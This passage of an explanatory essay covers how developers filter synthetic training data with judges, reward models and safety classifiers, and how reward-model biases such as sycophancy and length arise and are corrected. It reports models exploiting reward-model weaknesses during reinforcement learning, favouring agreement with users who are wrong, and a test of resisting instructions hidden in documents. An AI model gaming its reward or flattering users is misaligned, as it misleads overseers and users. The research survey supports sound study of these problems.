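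For a scenario in which each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of surviving this filter is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

A scenario with p = 0.5 almost always survives. The chance of survival is 56% with p = 0.95 or p = 0.05, and 15% with p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. The filter removes the extremes but does not balance the rest. If NVIDIA kept every successful run from the surviving scenarios, a scenario with p = 0.9 would contribute 11.4 conversations on average and one with p = 0.1 would contribute 1.6, so easier scenarios would still supply most of the data.

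Dropping scenarios that always fail also has a drawback. Some are impossible because a model wrote contradictory instructions, and removing these is clearly right. Others are possible but too hard for the current generator, and the filter removes them as well because both kinds always fail.

### Model judges in combination

Developers can use a model judge for almost any criterion they can put into words, including whether a task is possible at all. NVIDIA generated about 20,000 programming requests for *Nemotron 3 Super*, but many referred to existing code that a model attempting the task would not have. NVIDIA used a judge to remove these, leaving about 15,000. Whether a request depends on missing code is a fairly simple factual question, and a person could quickly check a sample of the judge's decisions.

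Filtering the financial data required more judgement. NVIDIA started with 565 expert-written questions about company filings and expanded them into hundreds of thousands by changing the companies and years. GPT-OSS-120B wrote five answers to each question. A larger model picked the best one for numerical accuracy, financial method and sound logic, and a smaller model discarded pairs without a complete, substantive answer. NVIDIA then removed outliers and duplicates, which left 366,243 pairs.

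NVIDIA checked database queries with five model critics and with syntax validators for three SQL dialects. A syntactically valid query can still return the wrong rows. NVIDIA does not mention running the queries, so the critics presumably had to catch such errors. The checks left 96,500 records from a larger set whose size NVIDIA does not disclose.

How much five critics add depends on how similar their mistakes are. Suppose each one misses half of the faulty queries and a single rejection is enough to remove a query. Five independent critics would together let through only 3% of the faulty queries, while five that all miss the same ones would let through 50%, the same share as a single critic. This rule also removes correct queries. If each critic wrongly rejects 10% of them, five independent critics would together reject 41%. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the critics were different models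 or how it combined their verdicts.

*FineInstructions* pairs its judge with a rule that at least 80% of each answer must consist of excerpts from the source document, which limits how much a generator can invent. The judge also removes answers that the document doesn't support. Neither gate tests whether the document itself is accurate.

In another part of the Super data, models simulated the user, the assistant and the results of the assistant's tool calls. A program and a model judge checked individual tool calls, and a judge also assessed whole conversations. This produced 1.5 million examples. A pass shows that a model judged the assistant's behavior to be good in an environment that another model made up. If the simulated tool returned something a real one never would, the assistant may have responded correctly to an unrealistic situation.

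Few reports on model judges give a threshold, and even fewer give an error rate. NVIDIA gives a threshold for the machine translations it used to pre-train Nemotron 3.5 Super. A model scored each translation from 0 to 100, and those that scored below 75 were rewritten and had to pass a second check. The same model wrote the translations, and NVIDIA warns that its scores may be biased in their favour.

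### Generative reward models

A generative reward model combines features of a judge and a reward model. It is a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its verdict, as a judge does, but it has been trained on human ratings instead of relying only on a prompt. The versions NVIDIA uses take a conversation and two possible responses, then score each response and rank the two.

NVIDIA trains them with reinforcement learning. People have rated each response in the training data from 1 to 5 and ranked each pair from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The reward for an assessment is

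$$R = -10\,I - |p_1 - g_1| - |p_2 - g_2| - |p_r - g_r|$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's predicted scores, p_r is its predicted ranking, and the g values are the corresponding human values. I is 1 if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. If people rated the responses 4 and 2 and gave the pair a ranking of 2, a model that predicts scores of 3 and 2 and a ranking of 3 gets a reward of −2. Each pair also appears with the two responses swapped, so that the model gains nothing from favouring a position.

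The formula does not depend on the written assessment, so a model that reaches the right scores through a bad argument gets the same reward as one that reaches them through a good argument. The assessments may still make the scores more accurate, but a developer who reads them cannot assume that they explain the verdict. The same limitation applies to reasoning that a developer keeps because the final answer was right.

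For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA built the reward model by training a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters on public and newly collected human preferences. This version can also take written principles into account, so the developer can change its criteria without retraining it. NVIDIA used these principles to steer the assistant's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity.

NVIDIA uses generative reward models mainly as a reward during reinforcement learning. It does not say why, but judging by its choice of tasks, the reason may be that most of its SFT data covers maths, code and tool use, which can be checked more exactly and with less compute. Open-ended chat has no such check, but a model's chat responses still have to be scored when it trains on them. Compute may also be a factor, because a generative reward model has to write an assessment for every comparison. NVIDIA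 trained the version for Nemotron 3.5 to reason more briefly, which made training faster.

NVIDIA also used a generative reward model as a gate when making chat data for Nemotron 3 Ultra. It drew several responses to each prompt from GLM-5 and had the reward model choose the best. In longer conversations, it deliberately left some weaker responses in the earlier turns and trained the student only on the final response, so the student practised recovering from an imperfect conversation without imitating its flaws.

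In the Ultra report, NVIDIA writes that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model during reinforcement learning, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable. Generative reward models reduced the problem, but "substantial failure cases still remain". So NVIDIA built a reward model from Ultra itself and trained it on more data. After each round of reinforcement learning, it looked for weaknesses in the resulting model and collected data aimed at them.

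NVIDIA gives no failure rates and describes no controlled comparison, so this is only an experienced developer's observation. The observation is plausible, since a stronger model can write a wider range of responses, and some of them will score higher than they deserve. But it concerns reinforcement learning. A gate that chooses among a few responses from GLM-5 applies much less optimization pressure, because nobody has trained GLM-5 to score well on that particular reward model.

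### How far judges have replaced scalar reward models

In 2024, NVIDIA filtered dialogues for Nemotron-4 with a reward model that output only numbers. Its 2026 descriptions of the SFT data for Nemotron 3 Super, Ultra and 3.5 Super mention filtering with programs, model judges, classifiers and a generative reward model, but not with a reward model that outputs only numbers.

Limited evidence from other developers supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek used rules and a judge for the reasoning samples in R1's SFT data, Motif Technologies reports using programs and model judges, and *FineInstructions* uses a small judge. Motif's data came mostly from NVIDIA, so its example is not fully independent. *FineInstructions* notes that its data would also suit off-the-shelf reward models, which suggests that it uses a judge partly for convenience. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues still counted reward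 models among the common filters. Scalar reward models have become less common as data gates, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without more disclosure from the closed laboratories.

Switching from a reward model to a model judge may matter less than it seems. A judge that gives scores from 1 to 5, with a cut-off at 4, is still a threshold filter and can have the same side effects. But the developer writes the judge's criterion in words and can revise it in an afternoon, whereas a reward model learns its criterion from thousands of comparisons.

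### Safety classifiers and written policies

Gates come closest to judging values when they check for safety. The usual tool is a classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. If 5% of the generated responses are unsafe, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the safe ones, about 0.5% of the responses that pass are unsafe, or about 240 in a set of 45,000. Such a classifier also passes needless refusals, because they contain nothing unsafe, so filtering with it alone could make an assistant more evasive.

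When a harmful action can be defined exactly, a program can replace the classifier. For Ultra, NVIDIA trained a teacher model to resist instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. Each test specifies an action the attacker wants, such as changing a record, and the model fails if it calls the corresponding tool with the attacker's chosen inputs. The result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but a model that made the same change with slightly different inputs would pass.

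OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, filters training data with a judge model that is given OpenAI's written safety policy. The generator receives a prompt with the relevant part of the policy and reasons about the policy before it answers. The judge grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the samples that score well. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the student on these samples, so the student has to learn the policy's content because it can't refer to the text.

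A reward model infers from many preference labels why people preferred one response, and it can infer the wrong reasons. A judge with a written policy applies a stated standard. The policy can require, for instance, that a response to a message about self-harm offer supportive resources rather than a bare refusal, or that honesty come before helpfulness when the two conflict. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on labels that put helpfulness before honesty. The developer can also revise a policy without collecting new preferences, and outsiders can read it and disagree with it.

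A model judge depends on the policy it is given. Where the policy is vague or doesn't cover a case, the judge falls back on general preferences from its own training, and the developer may not notice which judgments come from the policy and which from those preferences. The judge also needs the right part of the policy for each prompt. If an earlier step misclassifies a novelist's question about poison as a real threat, the judge may correctly apply the section it was given and approve a refusal that the developer never wanted. And if the generator and the judge misread a clause in the same way, the judge will approve the misreading as compliant.

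NVIDIA adopted part of this method for *Nemotron 3 Super*. It used each prompt's type and the output of several small classifiers to choose a response policy, such as refusing with a brief explanation, offering a helpline, or answering the harmless part of the request. A model then wrote reasoning about the request's safety, followed by a response meant to follow the policy. Finally, NVIDIA removed the responses that a content-moderation classifier flagged as unsafe.

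NVIDIA's pipeline used the assigned policies to guide the generator, but its final gate checked only for unsafe content. NVIDIA does not describe a judge that compared the finished responses with their policies. The gate would probably pass a curt refusal to somebody in distress, even if the policy called for a helpline.

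## What a reward model's score measures

A reward model's score predicts how a particular group of labellers would rate a response. The second premise of the argument for relying on a gate is that this score tracks what the developer wants. That holds only if the labellers wanted the same things as the developer, and the model learned what the labellers valued rather than something that tends to accompany it. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on open reward models.

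### Ten thousand rated pairs

The human ratings used to train Nemotron-4's reward model came from the HelpSteer2 dataset. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), a study that reuses the dataset, reports 10,679 prompts on roughly 1,000 topics. Each prompt has two responses with five ratings each, so the dataset contains about 107,000 ratings.

The guidelines from Wang and colleagues define every step of the scale. For helpfulness, a response gets 4 if it fully matches the spirit of the request, 2 if it is partly helpful but misses the overall goal, and 0 if it misses the essence of what the user wanted. The correctness scale also covers completeness, so a 4 requires that nothing is false and no necessary detail is missing, while a response with no misleading information gets 3 if it leaves a little out. A short, entirely accurate answer can therefore score a point lower than a longer, more complete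 one. If a reward model learns from such ratings to favour length, that preference is partly justified, because the added length sometimes supplies necessary detail.

NVIDIA trained the reward model on this data twice in batches of 128, or about 330 weight updates if each response counted as one example. The model then filtered or labelled up to 660,000 examples, about 60 for every pair that people had rated. This was feasible because the large base model could probably already represent most of what distinguishes one answer from another, so it mainly had to learn from the ratings which differences mattered. Where the ratings didn't make this clear, the reward model's scores depended on what the base model had learned before.

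The annotators' judgements were also used outside NVIDIA. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) lists HelpSteer2 among the sources of the Skywork preference collection, which many of the best open reward models were trained on.

### Labels from a model with written principles

A developer can replace human annotators with a language model that labels responses according to written principles. In *SALMON*, an early example, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a model choose between two of its own responses by one principle at a time, such as being concise. They trained a reward model on these choices with the principles in its input, so they could later change the standard by editing the principles.

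Their first set of principles had gaps that let the assistant raise its score during reinforcement learning in three ways: giving general advice instead of a solution, praising its own answer, and adding needless examples after solving a maths problem. The team wrote a new principle against each habit and reports that this worked well. The fix needed no new preference labels, but someone first had to read the outputs and notice the habits.

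Even an explicit principle may not control the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) started from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the constitution into 329 behaviours that a model can score separately, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Three open-weight models then wrote candidate responses, scored them on 89 of these behaviours, and ranked them using the constitution as a guide. For each model, the study fitted the weighted sum of behaviour scores that best reproduced that model's rankings. The weights show which behaviours went with a high rank.

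The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Yet the weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma 3 12B, close to zero for Qwen3 14B, and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. A gate that used a reward model fitted to Gemma's labels would thus have favoured sycophantic responses, even though those labels were based on the constitution. This would be true even if Gemma's labels favoured those responses because of another quality they shared, such as warmth, that the 89 scores captured poorly.

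### What the base model contributes

Two reward models trained on the same labels can score responses differently if they started from different language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined this by having reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt. Sorting the highest- and lowest-scoring words with tools from the psychology of language shows which values a model tends to reward. Publicly available reward models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma.

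The researchers traced the difference to the base models. Subtracting Gemma's log probability for a word from Llama's gives a score, and this score showed the same pattern of values as the finished reward models. The researchers also trained their own reward models on both families, controlling for the source and quantity of the preference data, and the differences persisted. A developer who chooses a base model for a reward model therefore also chooses some of the gate's values, usually without having examined them.

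### Features that raise the score

To find out whether a feature itself raises a score, researchers need pairs of responses that differ in little else. Bharadwaj's team built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

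Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and four reward models trained on the Skywork collection scored the same pairs. Averaged over all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

Lists had the strongest effect on the scores but caused the least disagreement between the reward models and people. The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people usually preferred it too. A gate that fills a dataset with bulleted answers may therefore be predicting human choices correctly. If the developer wants prose, the mistake is using those choices as the standard.

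The preference data explains part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. Reward models appear to have greatly amplified such slight tendencies. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences. The test was small and used only single questions in English, but the opposite signs are hard to attribute to noise.

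These results are also relevant to Nemotron-4, because NVIDIA's recommended formula rewards complexity. The complexity rating measures something close to jargon, one of the two features on which reward models and people disagreed most. NVIDIA's model was not tested, so its error could be smaller.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. To isolate the effect of length, they used school maths problems, each with a short correct answer (171 words on average), a long correct answer (477 words on average) and an incorrect answer. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

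All five models failed this test, though in different directions. An older model, based on Microsoft's DeBERTa, did little better than chance on the short answers but often chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models were worse at recognising a correct answer when it was long, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. The general warning that reward models favour long answers is therefore out of date, and developers have to measure the direction of each model's bias.

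Fein's team also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. A gate with this bias removes honest expressions of doubt more often than confident mistakes of similar quality, so the student model trains on fewer examples of admitting uncertainty.

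Last, the researchers tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they calculated how probable the text was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, then correlated this figure with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of some language models. Such a bias matters little if one generator writes all the candidates, but when a developer pools responses from several models, as NVIDIA now does, it can influence which model the student learns from.

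### Agreement with the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures how often reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user who is wrong. Its prompts are factual questions in which the user either makes a mistaken suggestion or challenges a correct answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average reward.

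With best-of-n selection, the share of selected responses that were sycophantic rose with n on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fell on the other prompts. The same gate can therefore make a dataset more sycophantic on some subjects and less on others, and an average over all prompts may hide both effects. The size of the effect also depends on the generator, since one that almost never accepts a false claim gives the gate almost no sycophantic responses to select.

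Shapira and colleagues also derive how this preference arises from human comparisons. Let P be the probability that raters prefer a given agreeing response to a given correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and there is unlimited data, the average lead of agreeing responses is

$$\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

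The logarithm gives lopsided pairs a large influence. Suppose that in 90% of pairs, 60% of raters prefer the correction, and in the remaining 10%, 99% prefer the agreeing response. Raters choose the correction in 54% of all comparisons. But the average on the right is 0.9 × (−0.405) + 0.1 × 4.595 = 0.095, so the learned reward favours agreement. Knowing how often raters choose the correction is therefore not enough to predict whether a reward model will favour it.

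To measure agreement with the user, Fein's team took only questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added a suggestion from the user and checked how often the model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
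| Skywork, on Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute for AI, on Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, on DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Ideal scores would be 0% and 100%. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so their differences come from the size and family of the base model. But the Skywork and Allen Institute models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ by more than 27 points on wrong suggestions, which suggests that the preference data and training method matter at least as much. The filter kept only the questions each model could answer, so each model faced a slightly different set.

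Replacing the reward model with a general model as judge doesn't solve the problem. In tests by Bharadwaj's team, people chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 50% of the time, while three proprietary models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of pairs.

### Correcting for length

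The simplest correction lowers the score for each extra word or character, much as NVIDIA's formula does for verbosity. Scoring several attributes separately makes such adjustments easy, but HelpSteer2 doesn't rate flattery or unjustified confidence.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared three corrections that need no retraining. The first subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each character. The second used regression to estimate the usual reward for a response of that length, then subtracted it. The third, their own, changed less than 2% of a model's neurons. It found those whose activity tracked length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words copied from the question, and held them at their median values.

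They tested the corrections on *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of answer pairs. In its easy pairs, the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs, the worse answer does. The table gives the accuracy of FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3.

| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
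| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression reversed the bias rather than removing it, and overall accuracy stayed the same. The penalty lost some accuracy on easy pairs but gained more on hard ones. The neuron edit caused the least damage but hardly improved this model, although it improved a smaller one by about two points on hard pairs.

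Some researchers reply that favouring longer answers is not purely an error. Fein and colleagues cite work that splits the appeal of a long answer into how desirable its content is and how much information it carries, so a correction that removes the whole effect of length also penalises useful detail. HelpSteer2's guidelines support this reply because they explicitly reward completeness. Fein and colleagues therefore require only that length not change the score when correctness is the same. This is a better target than making scores unrelated to length, but it requires examples whose correctness is known. It is hard to make an essay or a piece of advice three times as long and confirm that it is equally good.

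The choice of measure can also decide whether a correction seems to work. Shinoda's team used FsfairX to label preference pairs, keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. Adding the length penalty raised the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 37.8% to 44.0% on a measure that adjusts for length, but lowered it from 49.7% to 46.9% without that adjustment. Whether the penalty improved the gate depends on how far the preference for longer answers reflected better quality.

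Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a further problem with the regression method when they applied it to five reward models and a general set of instructions. The average correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured short responses, and in three of them the correlation was larger in magnitude than before the correction.

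The correction might help when a single threshold is applied to the whole dataset, because that gate depends on how scores relate to length across all prompts. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and with the correction it would select for brevity. In one of the tests on school maths problems, accuracy under best-of-n fell by 3.6 percentage points after the correction.

### Edits, retraining and rubrics

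Other corrections act inside the reward model. Fein's team took the internal activations for responses with a feature, such as hedging, and for the same responses without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p in the model's activation space. Before the final layer calculates the score, the method subtracts the part of the activations h that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

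Setting α = 1 removes the whole component. The edit reduced the bias against hedging in all five reward models. After it, a reward model still preferred a direct answer to a hedged one when it ranked the plain answers correctly, but preferred the hedged one when it ranked them wrongly. The scores must therefore have contained some information about the reward model's reliability, which the preference for confident wording had obscured.

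The length version of the edit also worked when the reward model was used to select answers. With 64 candidate answers to each school maths problem, it raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%, a small gain which shows that the correction didn't reduce accuracy there. The method failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with those who were wrong. Fein and colleagues concluded that no single direction separates the two kinds of agreement. They think the same is true of the bias towards particular models' styles.

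Retraining can reduce more complicated biases, but it needs suitable examples. Bharadwaj's team took the rejected response from existing preference pairs, had GPT-4o rewrite it with more of an unwanted feature, and trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen response. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did, so training against these features overcorrected.

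The rubric that Gaebler and colleagues built gives each behaviour a separate weight, so a developer can see that the weight on sycophancy is positive and change it before it does damage. The researchers changed that weight and used the adjusted rubric as a gate, choosing the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and training the model on the chosen candidates with SFT. They then had the trained models rate the same texts after the user claimed to like or dislike them. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including for kinds of text that were not in the training data.

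Some of the gap remained even under a heavy penalty. The researchers attribute part of it to grading errors, since a sycophantic response can still win if the grader gives it a low sycophancy score. As a more general safeguard, they refitted the weights so that desirable behaviours could not lower a response's score and undesirable ones could not raise it, and got similar results.

A rubric may also pass on fewer biases from the labels. The researchers flipped some preference labels towards gender stereotypes in job recommendations, then used different reward models to select SFT data. As more labels were flipped, models trained on data selected by standard neural reward models gave more stereotyped advice, while the advice from models trained on the rubric's selections hardly changed. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefits, so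 it had little way to learn the stereotype. This protection depends on the rubric lacking such an item, and a rubric also can't reward good behaviour that its items leave out.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

The features that raise a score are often correlated, so correcting for one changes how strongly the gate selects for the others. As an invented example, suppose that a score is the sum of quality, half of length and half of confidence, each measured in standard deviations. Quality is independent of the other two, but longer answers contain more hedging, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5.

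| | Correlation with original score | Correlation after removing the length term |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Length | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| Confidence | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The original score favored both long answers and confident ones, and these effects partly offset each other because long answers tended to hedge. Without the length term, a filter that keeps the top 10% raises average confidence by 0.78 standard deviations instead of 0.39. It also selects shorter answers than average. It selects for quality exactly as strongly as before, so a test of quality alone would show no change.

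Lamparth's team observed something similar in reinforcement learning, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for length. Under the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who looked only at response length and MMLU would have thought the penalty worked.

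Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which uses extra words and already lowers reward model scores. The experiment used one small model and one reward model. Reinforcement learning also applies much more pressure than a single round of filtering, so the same penalty would probably have a weaker effect on filtered data, but nobody has measured it in this setting.

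Length also correlates with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A gate that favours short answers could therefore also favour sycophantic ones, at least for requests of this kind. But in the reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty caused no significant change in sycophancy.

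A fixed test set cannot rule out such shifts. The team proves this by constructing four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, which differ only in the language model being optimised. In the first case, the correction works without side effects. In the second, it works but strengthens another bias. In the third, it strengthens another bias without improving the outputs, and in the fourth, it makes the outputs worse. Every score calculated from the test data is the same in all four cases. The team also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another bias.

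### What benchmark accuracy says about a gate

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is reasonable for some uses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in best-of-n selection, where the response that the reward model scores highest is used as the answer. The correlation was 0.87, so benchmark scores accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the selected answers' quality. Scores on the maths portion predicted results on maths and code especially well. *RM-Bench* also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores made better selections in code and maths.

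These results support using benchmarks to choose a gate for problems with right answers. But developers can often check such answers with a program, and need a reward model most for advice, explanation and conversation, where this evidence is weakest. In *RewardBench 2*, the correlation was already weaker for IFEval and for PopQA, a set of factual questions. A high correlation across reward models of very different quality is also little help in choosing among the best ones. Fein and colleagues note that the top five models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard are within about 5 points of each other.

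*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. This casts doubt on the weights in NVIDIA's recommended formula, since choosing weights to maximize the score on this benchmark can fit them to its quirks.

A higher score doesn't guarantee better preference labels either. Shinoda's team compared a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored 96.6% on RewardBench with a 2-billion-parameter one that scored 89.1% after the neuron edit. Llama trained on the small model's labels did slightly better on all three measures of quality. With Gemma, the large model's labels led to a higher win rate before adjusting for length and a similar one after.

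Benchmarks can also miss the biases altogether. Bharadwaj's retraining cut disagreement with people over vague answers by 22.8 points but left the average RewardBench score essentially unchanged. Fein's edit for hedging left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%. A developer cannot detect a large bias from a benchmark score that stays the same when the bias is removed. Benchmark questions also compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't test whether one threshold is fair to different prompts.

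A more direct test is to run the gate on responses from the generator the developer plans to use. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a corrected reward model with at least two language models, in best-of-n selection or a short training run. They advise measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. For a data gate, the developer would compare the kept responses with the generator's full output on each trait, which takes far less compute than training a student. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a good result would cover only the traits someone chose to measure.

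## What a filter does not detect

A developer who relies on a gate assumes that whatever it misses is harmless. Some misses are easy to fix. For example, a hallucination check rejects unsupported claims that a reward model accepts. Other misses remain however strict the gate is. A judge model can make the same mistakes as the generator, an acceptable answer can come from reasoning the developer would not want a student model to learn, and a dataset can pass on a trait that none of its samples displays.

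### When the judge resembles the generator

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour its own output. A judge may score its own answers higher than other models' answers because of this tendency or because its answers are better. To separate these causes, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the true quality of each answer.

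Even tests that control for quality can exaggerate self-preference. A judge is often unsure about questions it answered wrongly itself, so it may pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to see how much self-preference remained. In reproductions of four well-known papers, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported effects lost statistical significance.

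*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models rate sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list. When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. They scored a selection higher when it was labeled as their own, whether or not the label was true. A developer can prevent this bias by not telling the judge which model wrote a sample.

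Hiding which model wrote a response doesn't stop a judge from favoring a style the two share. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that score a student model trained on data from a related generator. The judge and generator may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to the same family. In each case, the student can pick up habits from the generator that the judge favors, which raises the student's score without any gain in quality.

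Li's team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. It trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the resulting students in pairs. The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%, the average would be 50% and the score would be 24%. Both judges read the same outputs, so differences in student quality cannot explain the gap.

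| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o, Gemini and related models. The older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are also weaker, so part of the drop to 2.8% may come from noisier verdicts, which pull every win rate towards 50%.

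When GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, the score was close to zero. Both judges could still share a bias, which would cancel out because the score measures only differences between them.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified the right one for 82.4% of responses. In a later test, having another model rewrite the responses in a neutral style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

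Li's experiments measured how judges evaluate finished students, not how they filter data. In the case closest to a gate, the generators only labelled preference pairs. The students first trained on human-written answers, then learned from the labels through DPO, and the leakage score fell to 5.2%. A judge's preferences thus seem to pass to a student much more weakly through its labels than through its writing.

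In a data gate, a judge's bias toward certain responses would matter most when responses from several generators compete for inclusion, as with the stylistic biases of reward models. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the responses that best match that bias would be removed last.

### When an independent judge helps

Judges and generators can share factual mistakes as well as preferences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a judge's answers as the standard for grading other models. When the judge and the model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

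Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of right answers. If the judge also accepts 10% of wrong answers, 2.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the judge shares most of the generator's misconceptions and accepts 60% of wrong answers, 13.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. Asking the same judge again would change little, because it would probably repeat the mistake.

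Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of k models is worth, given the average correlation φ between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one item in the whole set. Even a hundred judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones, because the equivalent number approaches 1 divided by the average correlation as judges are added.

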